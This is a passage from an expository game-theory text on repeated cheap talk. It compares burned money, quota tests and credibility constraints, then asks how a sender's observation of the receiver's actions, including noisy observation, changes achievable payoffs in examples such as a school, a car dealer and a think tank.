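The two senders would use a limited number of passes differently. The school gains 2 from placing a strong graduate and 1 from placing a weak one, so it would rather use a pass on the strong one. The dealer gains 2 from selling a bad car but only 1 from selling a good one, because the good car she gives up is worth 1 to her. She would rather use the pass on the bad car.

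### Exact equilibrium and burned money

Suppose each sender now gives advice every month, and the states are independent from month to month. The receiver cannot respond to cheating he never detects, but the sender's messages can still affect her own future because both players hear them. For example, a "pass" today can make the next months less favourable to the school.

Kuvalekar and colleagues show that this is formally equivalent to a single round of cheap talk in which the sender can also *burn money*, up to a cap. To burn money is to destroy some of one's own payoff in public while sending a message. The equivalence follows from a rearrangement of the sender's payoff. Let v be her highest equilibrium payoff at a given δ, let u(ω, m) be what she expects this month from sending m in state ω, and let w(m) be her average payoff from next month on. Sending m in state ω gives her

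(1 − δ) u(ω, m) + δ w(m).

Now define b(m) = δ (v − w(m)) / (1 − δ). Her payoff becomes

(1 − δ) [u(ω, m) − b(m)] + δ v.

The last term is the same for every message, so she chooses as if she were playing one round with a penalty b(m) for sending message m. The penalty is never negative, since no continuation can give her more than v, her best equilibrium payoff. It is largest when w(m) is her worst equilibrium payoff, which gives the cap. Averaging over states and messages gives v = E[u − b], so her long-run payoff is her expected payoff in a month minus the expected penalty.

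An earlier paper, *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005), studies burned money in the standard one-round cheap-talk model, in which the state lies on a line and the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does. If she can burn as much as she likes, she reveals everything in some equilibrium. As a cap on burning shrinks to zero, all equilibria approach those of plain cheap talk. In the repeated game, a low δ acts like a tight cap, because an impatient sender places little value on the future payoffs she could lose.

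The formula v = E[u − b] also explains why a blind sender cannot fully regain commitment. To earn the commitment payoff, she would have to burn nothing. Her choice among messages would then depend only on this month's payoff, so her behaviour would already be an equilibrium of a single round. Jain reports that a sender who falls short of the commitment payoff in one round also falls short in the repeated game, even in the limit of great patience.

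**The school.** At least one message must leave the employer with a belief of 0.3 or less, since his beliefs average 0.3. He doesn't hire after that message, and the school sends it for some weak graduates, so a weak graduate brings the school at most 0 after any burning. Take another message, after which he hires with probability h and the school burns b. The school must not prefer this message for weak graduates, so h − b ≤ 0. A strong graduate then brings at most 2h − b ≤ h ≤ 1. Altogether,

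v ≤ (0.3 × 1) + (0.7 × 0) = 0.3.

To reach 0.3, the school must burn 1 with each pass. Its worst equilibrium payoff is 0, so it can burn at most 0.3δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 1 only if δ ≥ 10/13, or about 0.77. Below that threshold, the school gets nothing, because v ≤ 0.3b by the inequalities above and b ≤ δv/(1 − δ). Together these imply v ≤ 0.3δv/(1 − δ), which then holds only for v = 0.

In one equilibrium that yields 0.3, the school reports honestly and the employer hires whoever passes. After every pass, communication ends for good with probability (1 − δ)/(0.3δ), as determined by a public random number. At δ = 10/13 the first pass always ends it. At δ = 0.9 the probability is 37 percent, and at δ = 0.99 it is 3.4 percent. Passing a weak graduate gains the school 1 immediately, but the risk of ending communication lowers its expected discounted future payoff by the same amount.

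Greater patience lets this relationship last longer but doesn't raise either side's payoff. Permanent honesty would give the school 0.6 and the employer 0.3, but at every δ above the threshold they get exactly half of that. They lose the other half because the employer cannot tell an honest pass from a dishonest one, so even honest passes have to put the relationship at risk.

Burning doesn't help the dealer. Any charge low enough that she still passes good cars is below 2h, her gain from passing a bad one, so she would pass all the bad cars too. The buyer would then refuse to buy, so no car changes hands in exact equilibrium at any δ.

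**A sender whose payoff ignores the state.** For such a sender, a message is worth the same in every state, so all the messages she uses in the first month must give her the same total:

v = (1 − δ) u(m) + δ w(m).

Since w(m) ≤ v, she can sustain v only if every message she uses brings her at least v in the current month, that is, u(m) ≥ v. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid showed, in a result Jain cites, that the best one-round payoff for a sender of this kind is the highest level she can secure with every message, given that the receiver's beliefs must average out to the prior. So v cannot exceed that payoff, and she gains nothing from repetition.

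The think tank that always prefers reform 2 illustrates the bound. For it to average more than 1, the lawmaker would have to adopt reform 2 with positive probability after every message. He adopts it only when his belief is at least 3/4, and his beliefs average 1/2 across messages, so this can't happen after every message. The think tank therefore gets no more than its one-round payoff of 1.

Even so, the lawmaker can benefit from the relationship. With Jain's payoffs, he gets 4 for adopting the good reform, 0 for adopting the wrong one and 3 for adopting neither. Suppose δ = 1/2, and the think tank reports honestly until it first recommends reform 2, after which communication ends. The think tank still averages 1, but the lawmaker averages 11/3, more than the 10/3 he could get at most from a single round. The same happens in one-round models where the sender actually burns money. *Robust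 Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) contains a construction in which burned money makes persuasion possible without raising the sender's payoff above her best cheap-talk payoff. In an example in *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication* (2024), a sender reveals her type by burning a payoff of 1, and again gains nothing by it.

Corrao and Dai (2026) show in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* that a mediator cannot give this kind of sender the commitment payoff either, unless direct talk would already do so. Their mediator is on the sender's side and commits to a random rule for passing on her reports, but cannot verify them. The sender can still sometimes do better with the mediator than with direct talk.

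### Lies that keep the frequencies unchanged

Many universities publish their grade distributions, and anyone can count how many top ratings a credit rating agency gives, but it is much harder to check which students or bonds deserved them. Lin and Liu therefore assume that a sender can depart from her announced policy only in ways that leave the overall frequency of each message unchanged. A policy is *credible* if no such departure would benefit her, given how the receiver responds. The receiver must also be playing his best reply to the policy.

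The dealer's commitment policy fails this test. Out of 100 cars, she is supposed to pass all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. She can instead fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The buyer still sees 60 passes and 40 fails, but her average payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and every car he buys is bad.

No other policy would lead to a sale either. If the buyer buys after one message, some of the cars with that message must be good. His beliefs average 0.3, so there must be another message after which he doesn't buy, and some of the cars with that message must be bad. The dealer can swap a good car from the first group with a bad car from the second without changing how often she sends each message. She then sells the bad car for 2 and keeps a good one worth 1, instead of selling the good car for 2 and keeping a bad one worth 0. Each swap gains her 1, so the only credible outcome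 is no sale. Lin and Liu find that a seller still cannot credibly disclose anything useful in a market where prices adjust to what buyers believe, although she would reveal everything if she could commit.

The school has no such temptation, because the same exchange would replace a strong hire worth 2 to it with a weak one worth 1. Its commitment policy, under which 60 percent of graduates pass, is therefore credible and earns it the full 0.9.

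Lin and Liu's general condition extends this from pairs to cycles. Take any list of state-action pairs that occur under the policy, (ω₁, a₁), …, (ωₙ, aₙ), and let each state receive the next state's action, with the last receiving the first's. The policy is credible if and only if

Σ u_S(ωᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ u_S(ωᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), where aₙ₊₁ = a₁,

for every such list. This resembles the permutation inequality for an observing sender. The difference is that one state can now lead to several actions, as it does when the school passes some weak graduates and fails others, and every pair that occurs has to survive the exchange.

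Three cases follow.

- If the sender's payoff ignores the state, an exchange never changes her total, so every policy is credible. The same holds if her payoff is the sum of one part that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action.
- If a higher state makes higher actions more attractive to one player and less attractive to the other, as with the dealer and the buyer, no useful information survives.
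- If a higher state makes higher actions more attractive to both, and the receiver has only two actions, the sender loses nothing compared with commitment. The school is an example.

With more than two actions, the sender may not be able to gain from communicating even if both players find higher actions more attractive in the high state. Lin and Liu give an example with two states and four ordered actions. Silence gives the sender 0.8, and with commitment she could get 0.8375 by inducing the two middle actions. The receiver takes those actions only when he is unsure of the state, so each of them must sometimes follow both states. But the sender would then switch to inducing the higher action in the high state and the lower one in the low state, so she can't credibly get more than 0.8.

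### How quotas enforce the frequencies

Lin and Liu assume that the sender cannot change the frequencies of her messages, and Jain derives this restriction from repeated play. In the one-round model, each message m has a fixed frequency λ(m), the sender may deviate only to policies with the same frequencies, and the receiver plays his best reply. Jain proves that every equilibrium payoff of this model is a uniform equilibrium payoff of the repeated game with a blind sender. Any mixture of these payoffs is also a uniform equilibrium payoff, even if they come from different frequencies, because the players can divide time between them. With independent states, the repeated game has no other uniform equilibrium payoffs.

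The receiver enforces the frequencies with a quota test. In each block of 100 months, the school has 60 passes and 40 fails. The employer hires every graduate who passes until he has hired 60, then hires nobody for the rest of the block. If the school uses up its fails first, he hires everyone who remains. He therefore hires exactly 60 graduates per block whatever the school reports, and the school does best when those 60 include all the strong ones.

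Once a quota has run out, the employer may have to act against his best reply. Refusing a graduate who passed doesn't lower his payoff, because at a belief of one half he is indifferent between hiring and refusing. But hiring a graduate who failed lowers his payoff by 1, and he knows this when he hires. By the binomial formula, this happens on average about twice in a 100-month block and about 20 times in a 10,000-month block. Refusing these graduates would therefore gain him about 0.02 a month with the shorter blocks and 0.002 with the longer ones. Sufficiently long blocks make the gain arbitrarily small, so for δ close enough to 1 the strategies satisfy the definition of uniform equilibrium.

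For the school and the employer, the resulting payoffs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0), which are the payoffs from babbling, honesty and the commitment policy, respectively. The employer does best under honesty, where he gets 0.3. The school can get more than 0.6 only by placing weak graduates with him, which lowers the most he can earn. The dealer and her buyer can get only the no-sale payoffs (0.3, 0).

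A persistent state complicates the sender's task because the receiver's belief after one message carries over into the next month. Suppose each graduate has the same ability as the last one with probability 1/2, and otherwise has an ability drawn afresh. The school wants every pass to bring the employer's belief back to exactly one half. After a pass, the next graduate is strong with probability 0.4, so the school passes all strong graduates and two thirds of the weak ones. After a fail, that probability is 0.15, so it passes all strong graduates and 3/17 of the weak ones. It still passes 60 percent of graduates in the long run. Jain shows that this adjustment is always possible under the pseudo-renewal condition, which nearly coincides with Assumption A. For other chains, it works for some sets of beliefs but not for others.

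Persistence also lets the receiver test more than message frequencies. In one of Jain's examples, there are two states, and the state stays the same from month to month with probability 2/3. The sender reveals the state in odd months and must repeat her message in the following even month, or the receiver will ignore her for good. If she reported the wrong state in every odd month, her payoff in those months would rise from 1/2 to 1, and the receiver could not detect this by counting messages. But she would have to repeat each false message a month later, which would lower her payoff in even months from 8/3 to 11/6, so she prefers to be honest. The receiver averages 7/3, whereas he gets at most 2 in any equilibrium of the one-round model with fixed frequencies, or any mixture of such equilibria. The full set of uniform equilibrium payoffs for persistent states is still unknown.

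### Why the two answers differ

Both results are correct. The table gives the sender's highest payoff in each game with independent states. The exact figure for the school requires δ ≥ 10/13.

| Sender | One round | Exact equilibrium | Uniform equilibrium | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Think tank | 1 | 1 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Dealer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Burned money and quotas both make the sender give something up to send a message. If each pass lowers the school's payoff by 1, the school is willing to pass all strong graduates and 3/7 of the weak ones, exactly as under commitment. In exact equilibrium, this loss has to come out of its own future payoff. The school passes 60 percent of graduates, so of the 0.9 it earns, it burns 0.6 and keeps 0.3. Under a quota, each pass leaves the school one fewer to give later in the block. If it fails the current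 graduate, it can still use that pass later, so no payoff is destroyed.

This also explains why the dealer does equally badly under both standards. Exchanges that preserve the frequencies leave the total amount burned unchanged. Any such exchange that is profitable without charges is also profitable with them, so burning money cannot support a policy that fails Lin and Liu's test. With independent states, a blind sender's exact equilibrium payoff therefore cannot exceed her best uniform equilibrium payoff.

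Quotas avoid the waste by rewarding the school for restraint, but an exact equilibrium cannot provide that reward. Suppose ten months remain in a block and the school still has nine passes. It can expect a total payoff of about 12, or 1.2 a month, which is more than the commitment payoff. The employer has to hire nine graduates, of whom only about three are strong, and he loses about 3 in total. In an exact equilibrium he would refuse, since the school would never find out. The inequality w(m) ≤ v expresses the same limit, because it means that after any message the school's future payoff can be worse than its best equilibrium payoff but not better. If the employer always played his best reply, leftover passes would be worth less than they are under the quota, and the school would have no reason to save them.

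The school's best payoff also depends on the order of the limits. It falls to 0.3 if we fix any δ above 10/13 and let the tolerated gain from deviating shrink to zero, but the school can get close to 0.9 if we fix any small positive tolerated gain and let δ approach 1. The employer acts against his interest whenever the numbers of passes and fails drift away from the quotas, which happens in the ordinary course of play. The quota strategies therefore violate the conditions for Nash equilibrium by a small margin, and not only the additional requirements that perfect Bayesian equilibrium imposes after unexpected events.

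The weight the higher figures deserve depends on why the sender is honest. The school loses 1 whenever it passes a weak graduate instead of a strong one, so it has a reason to use its passes as planned. The think tank has no such reason and, like the adviser with a flat commission, prefers to use its favourable reports early. If it may recommend reform 2 in 66 of 99 months and δ = 0.999, it gains about 0.011 a month by recommending it in the first 66 regardless of the facts. Uniform equilibrium allows it to forgo that gain. But if it took the gain, its messages would carry no information, and a lawmaker who expected this would adopt neither reform.

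Small changes in the sender's payoff can matter just as much. If an unsold good car were worth nothing to the dealer, her payoff would not depend on quality, and she could earn the commitment payoff of 1.2 in uniform equilibrium. If it were worth 0.01, she would gain 0.01 each time she sold a bad car in place of a good one, and no cars would be sold in equilibrium.

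## What exactly does seeing the actions add?

If the sender sees the receiver's actions, she can hold him to promises that he would otherwise break. Observation therefore helps when the receiver has something worth promising. It does not change the sender's own temptation to lie, because the receiver still sees only her messages.

When states are independent, letting the sender see the receiver's actions never removes an equilibrium payoff. Renault and colleagues prove this by taking any equilibrium in which she can't see them and rewriting the receiver's strategy so that each action depends only on the messages so far, not on his own earlier actions. After every sequence of messages he plays each action as often as before, so nobody's payoff changes. The two strategies would still be an equilibrium if the sender could see his actions, because she would learn nothing useful from them. Jain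 notes that the quota strategies built for a sender who can't see the actions remain a uniform equilibrium when she has full feedback.

### The three-state game played both ways

In the three-state game, both players want L in ω₀. In ω₁ the sender wants M and the receiver wants R, and in ω₂ these preferences are reversed. A sender who sees the receiver's actions can get a payoff close to 1, while one who doesn't can get at most 2/3, even if she can commit to a rule for sending messages.

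To see why, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the receiver attaches to the three states after a message. His action then gives the players these expected payoffs:

| Action | Receiver | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| L | p₀ | p₀ |
| M | p₂ | p₁ |
| R | p₁ | p₂ |

A receiver whom nobody watches plays his best reply. He plays M only if p₂ ≥ p₁, so M gives the sender p₁, which is at most (p₁ + p₂)/2. He plays R only if p₁ ≥ p₂, so R gives her p₂, which is again at most (p₁ + p₂)/2. L gives her p₀. Whatever he plays, she therefore expects no more than

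p₀ + (p₁ + p₂)/2.

His beliefs average 1/3 for each state, so this bound averages 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. The argument doesn't depend on why she sends her messages, so it also covers a sender with commitment.

The sender can get a payoff of 2/3 in a single round by saying only whether the state is ω₀. If it is, the receiver plays L, and if not, he plays M or R with equal probability. A false answer would give her 0 in any state, so she has no reason to lie.

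The table also shows that a blind sender's expected payoff never exceeds the receiver's in any month. With independent states, the permutation inequality applies to her too, because every blind equilibrium payoff is also an observed one. Her long-run payoff must therefore be at least as high as his. The two long-run payoffs must then be equal, so only the side from (1/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 2/3) of the triangle of observed payoffs remains.

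An observing sender can leave that side with a simple scheme. Suppose the states are independent, and each month runs as follows:

1. She reports the state honestly.
2. Both players see a public random number.
3. After a report of ω₀, he plays L. After a report of ω₁ or ω₂, the number tells him to play her preferred action with probability λ and his own with probability 1 − λ.

If he ever disobeys, both babble forever. While the scheme lasts, she averages (1 + 2λ)/3 and he averages 1 − 2λ/3.

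He is tempted when the number favours her, because his own preferred action would bring him 1 instead of 0. Babbling would then give him 1/3 a month, which is (2/3)(1 − λ) less than he gets by cooperating. He therefore obeys if

(1 − δ) ≤ δ (2/3)(1 − λ).

With λ = 3/4, she gets 5/6 and he gets 1/2, which requires δ ≥ 6/7. More generally, the highest λ he will accept gives her 2 − 1/δ and him 1/δ − 2/3. At δ = 3/4 she gets 2/3, no more than a sender who can't see the actions. At δ = 0.9 she gets about 0.89. Her payoff approaches 1 as δ approaches 1 but never reaches it, because at λ = 1 he would earn only his babbling payoff and have nothing to lose.

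In this scheme, the receiver doesn't need to set quotas or count the sender's reports to keep her honest. In ω₁, the truth gives her λ, a report of ω₂ gives her 1 − λ and a report of ω₀ gives her 0. The same holds in ω₂ with the labels exchanged, and in ω₀ any lie reduces her payoff from 1 to 0. Her reports don't affect later months, so she tells the truth whenever λ ≥ 1/2, even if she cares only about the current month.

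The sender must not see the random number before she reports. If she did, she would name the wrong conflict state whenever the number favoured the receiver, and get her preferred action every time. The number also has to be public. Renault and colleagues give another game in which patient players can approach the payoffs (2, 7/6) with a public draw but not without one.

### Paying for information

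The sender earns 5/6, which is more than her commitment payoff of 2/3. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to how she sends messages, but the receiver still chooses the action that suits him best after hearing one. Here, in most conflict months, he takes an action he would not otherwise choose, and in return he keeps learning the state.

The think tank can trade its advice for favorable decisions in the same way. If the lawmaker adopts reform 2 whenever it is good and also half the time when reform 1 is good, the think tank averages 7/4, more than its commitment payoff of 5/3. Reform 2 is then good only two times in three when he adopts it, but he requires three in four, so on that month's evidence he would do better to adopt neither reform. However, he also gets reliable advice to adopt reform 1, and over time he averages 3, the same as his babbling payoff. By the folk theorem for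 senders whose payoffs do not depend on the state, patient players can get as close to these payoffs as they like, provided the think tank sees the lawmaker's actions.

### Keeping the receiver to a test

Observation can also help when the receiver makes no such payment on average. If the school cannot see whom the employer hires, it earns at most 0.3 in exact equilibrium, well below its commitment payoff of 0.9, because the employer will not honour a quota. If it can see whom he hires, it can stop giving him useful grades when he breaks the quota.

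The two-month scheme from the investment game shows the difference. The school grades honestly in odd months, and in even months the employer does the opposite of what he did the month before.

If the school passes a weak graduate in an odd month, it gains 1 but loses a hire worth 1.3 on average a month later, so it grades honestly if δ ≥ 10/13. The employer earns 0.3 on average in odd months. In even months he hires a graduate of unknown ability with probability 0.7 and loses 0.4 on each such hire, an average loss of 0.28 per even month. He therefore gains only 0.02 over the two months before discounting, and he will hire in an even month only if δ is at least about 0.963. When both players are very patient, the school averages about 0.755 a month, two and a half times what it could get if it could not see the employer's actions.

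A school that cannot see whether the employer hires could not use this scheme. The employer would never hire in even months, so the school would have no reason to fail anyone in odd months.

Longer blocks with quotas bring the school's payoff closer to 0.9. If the school reports ability honestly and the employer hires every strong graduate and 40 percent of the weak ones, chosen by public draw, the school averages 0.88 and the employer 0.02. Both of Renault and colleagues' conditions hold strictly, so patient players can approach these payoffs in exact equilibrium. The employer can also benefit when his actions are observed. He gets 0.3 under full honesty, and observation lets the players come close to that payoff. In the equilibrium without observation that gave the school 0.3, he got only 0.15.

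The table compares the highest payoff each sender can reach or approach when states are independent and players are very patient.

| Sender | Blind, exact | Blind, uniform | Observing, exact | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-state game | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Think tank | 1 | 5/3 | 7/4 | 5/3 |
| School | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dealer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Uniform equilibrium already allows the employer to depart from his best reply on rare occasions, so under that definition seeing the actions does not raise the school's best payoff. It still adds something for the think tank and in the three-state game, where the receiver acts against his immediate interest too often for the departures to be negligible.

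### Where observation is worth nothing

The used-car dealer gains nothing by watching her buyer. Suppose he buys good cars with probability h and bad ones with probability l. The permutation inequality requires l ≥ h, because she prefers to part with bad cars. He gets at least his babbling payoff of 0 only if 0.3h ≥ 0.7l. Both conditions hold only when h and l are zero, so he never buys. He might accept a few bad purchases in return for honest advice, but the dealer has no incentive to give it, even when she can see what he does.

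When the receiver has only two actions, as the employer does, observation also can't take the sender past her commitment payoff, though it may help her reach it. Call the actions a and b, and suppose the receiver gets at least v_R on average. If he replaced every a with b, he would always play b, which gives him at most v_R. So on average he doesn't gain by playing b when the agreement calls for a, and by the same argument he doesn't gain by playing a when it calls for b. A sender with commitment could therefore have persuaded him to follow the same pattern by recommending the actions.

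With three actions the argument fails, because the receiver can depart from one recommendation and still benefit from the others. In the three-state game at λ = 3/4, he averages 1/2 by following the scheme, above his babbling payoff of 1/3. But if he played R whenever the scheme called for M, and M whenever it called for R, he would average 5/6 until the sender reacted.

In the investment game, which has two states and two actions, a blind adviser can obtain the whole triangle of observed payoffs in uniform equilibrium. Babbling gives the corner (2, 1) and honesty gives (1.75, 1.5). To reach (1.5, 1), she calls half of the good projects bad, which leaves the client just willing to stay out after hearing "bad". The adviser cannot profit by rearranging her reports in any of these cases, so a quota test can enforce them all.

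### When the state never changes

A receiver rewards the sender for information only if he expects to need more of it, so these rewards are harder to sustain when the state is persistent. In the three-state scheme with λ = 3/4, a receiver who has just learned that the state is ω₁ can play R and keep profiting from it until the state changes. Suppose that each month the state is redrawn with some fixed probability and otherwise stays the same. If the redraw is certain, the receiver obeys when δ ≥ 6/7. If its probability is 1/10, he obeys only when δ is at least about 0.979, and if it is 1/100, the threshold is about 0.998.

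If the state never changes, no δ is high enough, because the sender has nothing left to withhold once the receiver knows the state. Renault and colleagues point out that the limit set of payoffs therefore jumps when the state becomes permanent, although the set at a fixed δ does not.

In Aumann and Maschler's original model, the state is fixed, both players act and see each other's actions, and payoffs are long-run averages. The informed player's actions can reveal the state if they depend on it. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates this with a zero-sum game. States a and b are equally likely. The informed player chooses a row, the uninformed player chooses a column, and the entries are the informed player's payoffs.

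| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

He can hold her to 0 if she reveals the state, by playing Middle in a or Left in b, or if she ignores what she knows, by playing Right. She does best to reveal a little, by picking top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b, and then repeating the row she picked forever. After seeing top, he thinks a has probability 3/4, and his three columns give her 3, 1 and 1. Bottom is symmetric, so she can guarantee 1. Aumann and Maschler's general formula for this guarantee is Cav u, the concavification of u, where u is her value when she reveals nothing. The formula for the commitment payoff also uses concavification.

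Forges shows that when the informed player only sends messages, which do not directly affect anyone's payoff, the receiver must play a best reply to his belief once the talking is over. This is because he can secure that payoff on his own, and a sender who reveals nothing more cannot offer him a higher one. Payoffs from before the last message do not help her either, because a finite number of months does not affect a long-run average. So in the three-state game with a fixed state, the 2/3 bound also holds for a sender who sees the receiver's actions. If the state were redrawn every month, she could approach 1.

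Seeing the actions can still help in another way, by letting the receiver communicate back to the sender. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, characterised all the equilibria of the fixed-state game in which both players see every action. Each amounts to a random choice among plans that reveal nothing further. The players make that choice through a series of signals from the informed player and *jointly controlled lotteries*. In the simplest lottery, the players simultaneously pick 1 or 2 with equal probability, then follow one plan if the numbers match and another if they differ. Neither player can rig the lottery alone, because the chance of a match stays at one half as long as the other picks this way.

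A blind sender can't take part in such a lottery, because she never learns what the receiver picked. Unless a public random number replaces the lottery, all her messages amount to one long message. Forges gives examples in which an informed player does better, whatever the state, if she can signal, hold a lottery and then signal again. In one, a job candidate with particular tastes for different tasks gains a great deal from being able to talk to an employer without a deadline fixed in advance.

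These results apply to players who do not discount the future. With discounting, early months count, and more may be possible. Renault and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Golosov, Skreta, Tsyvinski and Wilson for a model in which the state lies on a line and never changes. In that model, complicated equilibria fully reveal the state in finite time for some priors.

A sender whose payoff does not depend on the state gains nothing from the longer conversation. Habu, Lipnowski and Ravid (2024), in *Knowing the informed player's payoffs and simple play in repeated games*, show that she can attain any of her equilibrium payoffs by revealing information only in the opening stages. Corrao and Dai likewise note that extended cheap talk gives such a sender no more than a single round does. If the same reform were good forever, the think tank could therefore earn no more than 1, whether or not it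 saw the lawmaker's decisions. Habu and colleagues' result does not extend to the uninformed player, because some of that player's equilibrium payoffs require the sender to reveal information later.

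## What happens when the sender's view of the actions is noisy, partial or late?

A sender who sees every action never has to carry out her threat to stop advising the receiver, because he obeys and she knows it. If she sees only a noisy signal of his actions, she will sometimes have to stop advising him when he did nothing wrong. How much harm the noise does depends mainly on whether he sees the signal too. In the three-state game, very patient players can make up for almost any amount of noise in a signal that both of them see. A noisy signal that only the sender sees may not help her at all.

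No published theorem covers a sender who observes the actions with noise, so most of the theorems below come from general repeated games in which nobody has private information about a state. The figures for the three-state game are calculated directly using the same methods with independent states.

### A public signal that is sometimes wrong

Edward Green and Robert Porter described the basic problem in a 1984 model of a cartel. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so a low price can mean that someone secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a trigger. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the low price. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

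The λ scheme in the three-state game has the same problem. A month is a *favour month* if the sender reports ω₁ or ω₂ and the public random number requires the receiver to play the sender's preferred action. A fraction 2λ/3 of months are favour months, and in each the receiver could gain 1 by disobeying. Suppose that after every favour month both players see a signal, "obeyed" or "disobeyed", which is wrong with probability ε. After a "disobeyed" signal, a public draw determines whether they babble for ever.

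Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti supplied the standard method for such games in 1990. They split each player's average payoff v into this month's payoff u and the average payoff w(y) that follows each public signal y:

v = (1 − δ) u + δ Σ p(y) w(y), summing over the signals y,

where p(y) is the probability of y if everyone obeys. A set of payoff pairs is *self-generating* if the players can produce each pair in the set this way, with promises w(y) that also lie in the set and that make obedience optimal today. Every pair in such a set is then an equilibrium payoff, so nobody has to write down strategies for the whole infinite game.

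For the receiver, let x be the expected fall in his future payoffs after a bad signal, measured in units of one month's payoff. Disobeying raises the probability of a bad signal from ε to 1 − ε, so he obeys if (1 − 2ε)x ≥ 1. The smallest sufficient penalty is x = 1/(1 − 2ε). An obedient receiver still suffers it with probability ε, at an expected cost of ε/(1 − 2ε) per favour month. His average payoff is therefore

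1 − (2λ/3) − (2λ/3) × ε/(1 − 2ε) = 1 − (2λ/3)k, where k = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

This loss does not depend on the discount factor, because more patient players care more about the future they lose but can also make each bad signal less likely to end communication. It follows from a formula that Abreu, Pearce and Paul Milgrom derived in 1991. If cheating gains a player g and makes the bad signal ℓ times as likely, the threat lowers an honest player's expected payoff by g/(ℓ − 1) each time he is tempted. Here g = 1 and ℓ = (1 − ε)/ε.

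Babbling costs the sender even more than it costs him. Her loss from a breakdown is λ/(1 − λ) times as large as his, and her average payoff works out at

1/3 + (2λ/3)(1 − kλ)/(1 − λ).

The best choice of λ is 1 − √((k − 1)/k), which gives her 1/3 + (2/3)(√k − √(k − 1))².

| Error rate ε | Best λ | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
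| 20% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At an error rate of 10 percent, the sender gets 2/3, no more than a sender who sees nothing, and at higher rates she would do better to ignore the signal. At 2 percent, she gets 5/6 if δ is at least 0.926. At δ = 0.926, the first bad signal ends communication, which lasts about 88 months on average. At δ = 0.99, a bad signal ends communication only 13 percent of the time, so it lasts about 690 months on average, but neither player's average payoff is higher.

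These figures hold only when the players respond to one signal at a time and punish with permanent babbling.

Releasing the signals in batches can reduce the waste. Suppose a third party publishes the signals only after every third favour month, and the players punish only if all three are bad. With ε = 10 percent, an obedient receiver is punished with probability 0.001 per batch. A single breach raises that probability to 0.009, so a penalty worth 125 months' payoffs is enough to deter the breach. An obedient receiver then loses an average of 0.125 per batch, instead of 0.125 per favour month. The sender's best payoff rises from 2/3 to 7/9, provided δ is above about 0.999. The receiver must not learn the signals early, because if he knew that the first of the three was good, he could safely disobey in the other two months.

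Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce introduced this kind of delay. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) point out in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives* that it brings large gains in models where players can punish only by destroying future payoffs. It matters much less when they can transfer payoffs from one player to the other.

### Moving payoffs instead of destroying them

After a bad signal, the players could also raise λ for a while. This would shift payoff from the receiver to the sender without changing their total, which is always 4/3 under the scheme. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin use such transfers to avoid the efficiency loss in their 1994 folk theorem.

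The three-state game allows a simple version. The players keep an account of the receiver's promised average payoff v, which lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Each month they set λ = 3(1 − v)/2, which gives him v and her 4/3 − v. After a favour month they adjust the account, using

D = (1 − δ)/(δ(1 − 2ε)).

1. A good signal raises v by εD.
2. A bad signal lowers v by (1 − ε)D.
3. If v reaches 1/3, both babble for ever.
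4. If v reaches 2/3, she says only whether the state is ω₀ from then on, which gives both players 2/3.

If the receiver obeys, v stays the same on average. Disobeying gains him 1 today but lowers v by (1 − 2ε)D on average, which exactly cancels the gain. When a full step would take v past an end point, a public random draw sets v without changing its expected value. The sender reports the state honestly because λ never falls below 1/2.

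With an error rate of 10 percent and δ = 0.99, a bad signal lowers the receiver's promised payoff v by only about 0.011. If v starts at about 0.41, the sender averages about 0.90. At δ = 0.999, she can get about 0.96. With permanent babbling as the only punishment, she gets 2/3 at any δ.

Babbling has to remain as a last resort, because a receiver who could count on learning the state every month would always take his preferred action and get 1. In the example with δ = 0.99, the account eventually reaches 1/3 about three times in four, but usually so late that the breakdown lowers the sender's average payoff by only about 0.02.

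The players can reach the corners (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3) of the payoff triangle without monitoring. By mixing these corners with the account scheme, very patient players can get close to every point of the triangle at any error rate below one half. They cannot get payoffs outside the triangle, because noise does not reduce the sender's incentive to swap her reports, and the receiver can still ignore her. Public noise therefore leaves the limit set in this game unchanged.

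#### Telling the players' deviations apart

Payoffs can move from one player to the other only if the signals show whose fault a bad outcome was. Levine and colleagues require play for which no deviation by one player gives the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by the other. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, in *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, state a version in terms of the changes that each player's deviations cause in that distribution:

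- Every deviation, including every random mixture of deviations, must change the distribution.
- No deviation by one player may change it in the same direction as a deviation by the other.
- No deviation by one player may change it in exactly the opposite direction.

In a partnership game studied by Roy Radner, Roger Myerson and Eric Maskin, two partners share an output that depends on both their efforts. When output is low, nobody can tell who shirked, so the only option is to punish both.

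In the sender-receiver game, the public outcome is a message followed by a signal of the action. Within a month, the sender can change only how often each message is sent, and the receiver can change only how often a bad signal follows each message, so no deviation by one can look like a deviation by the other, or like the opposite of one. The receiver's profitable deviations are also detectable, because disobeying in a favour month makes a bad signal more likely.

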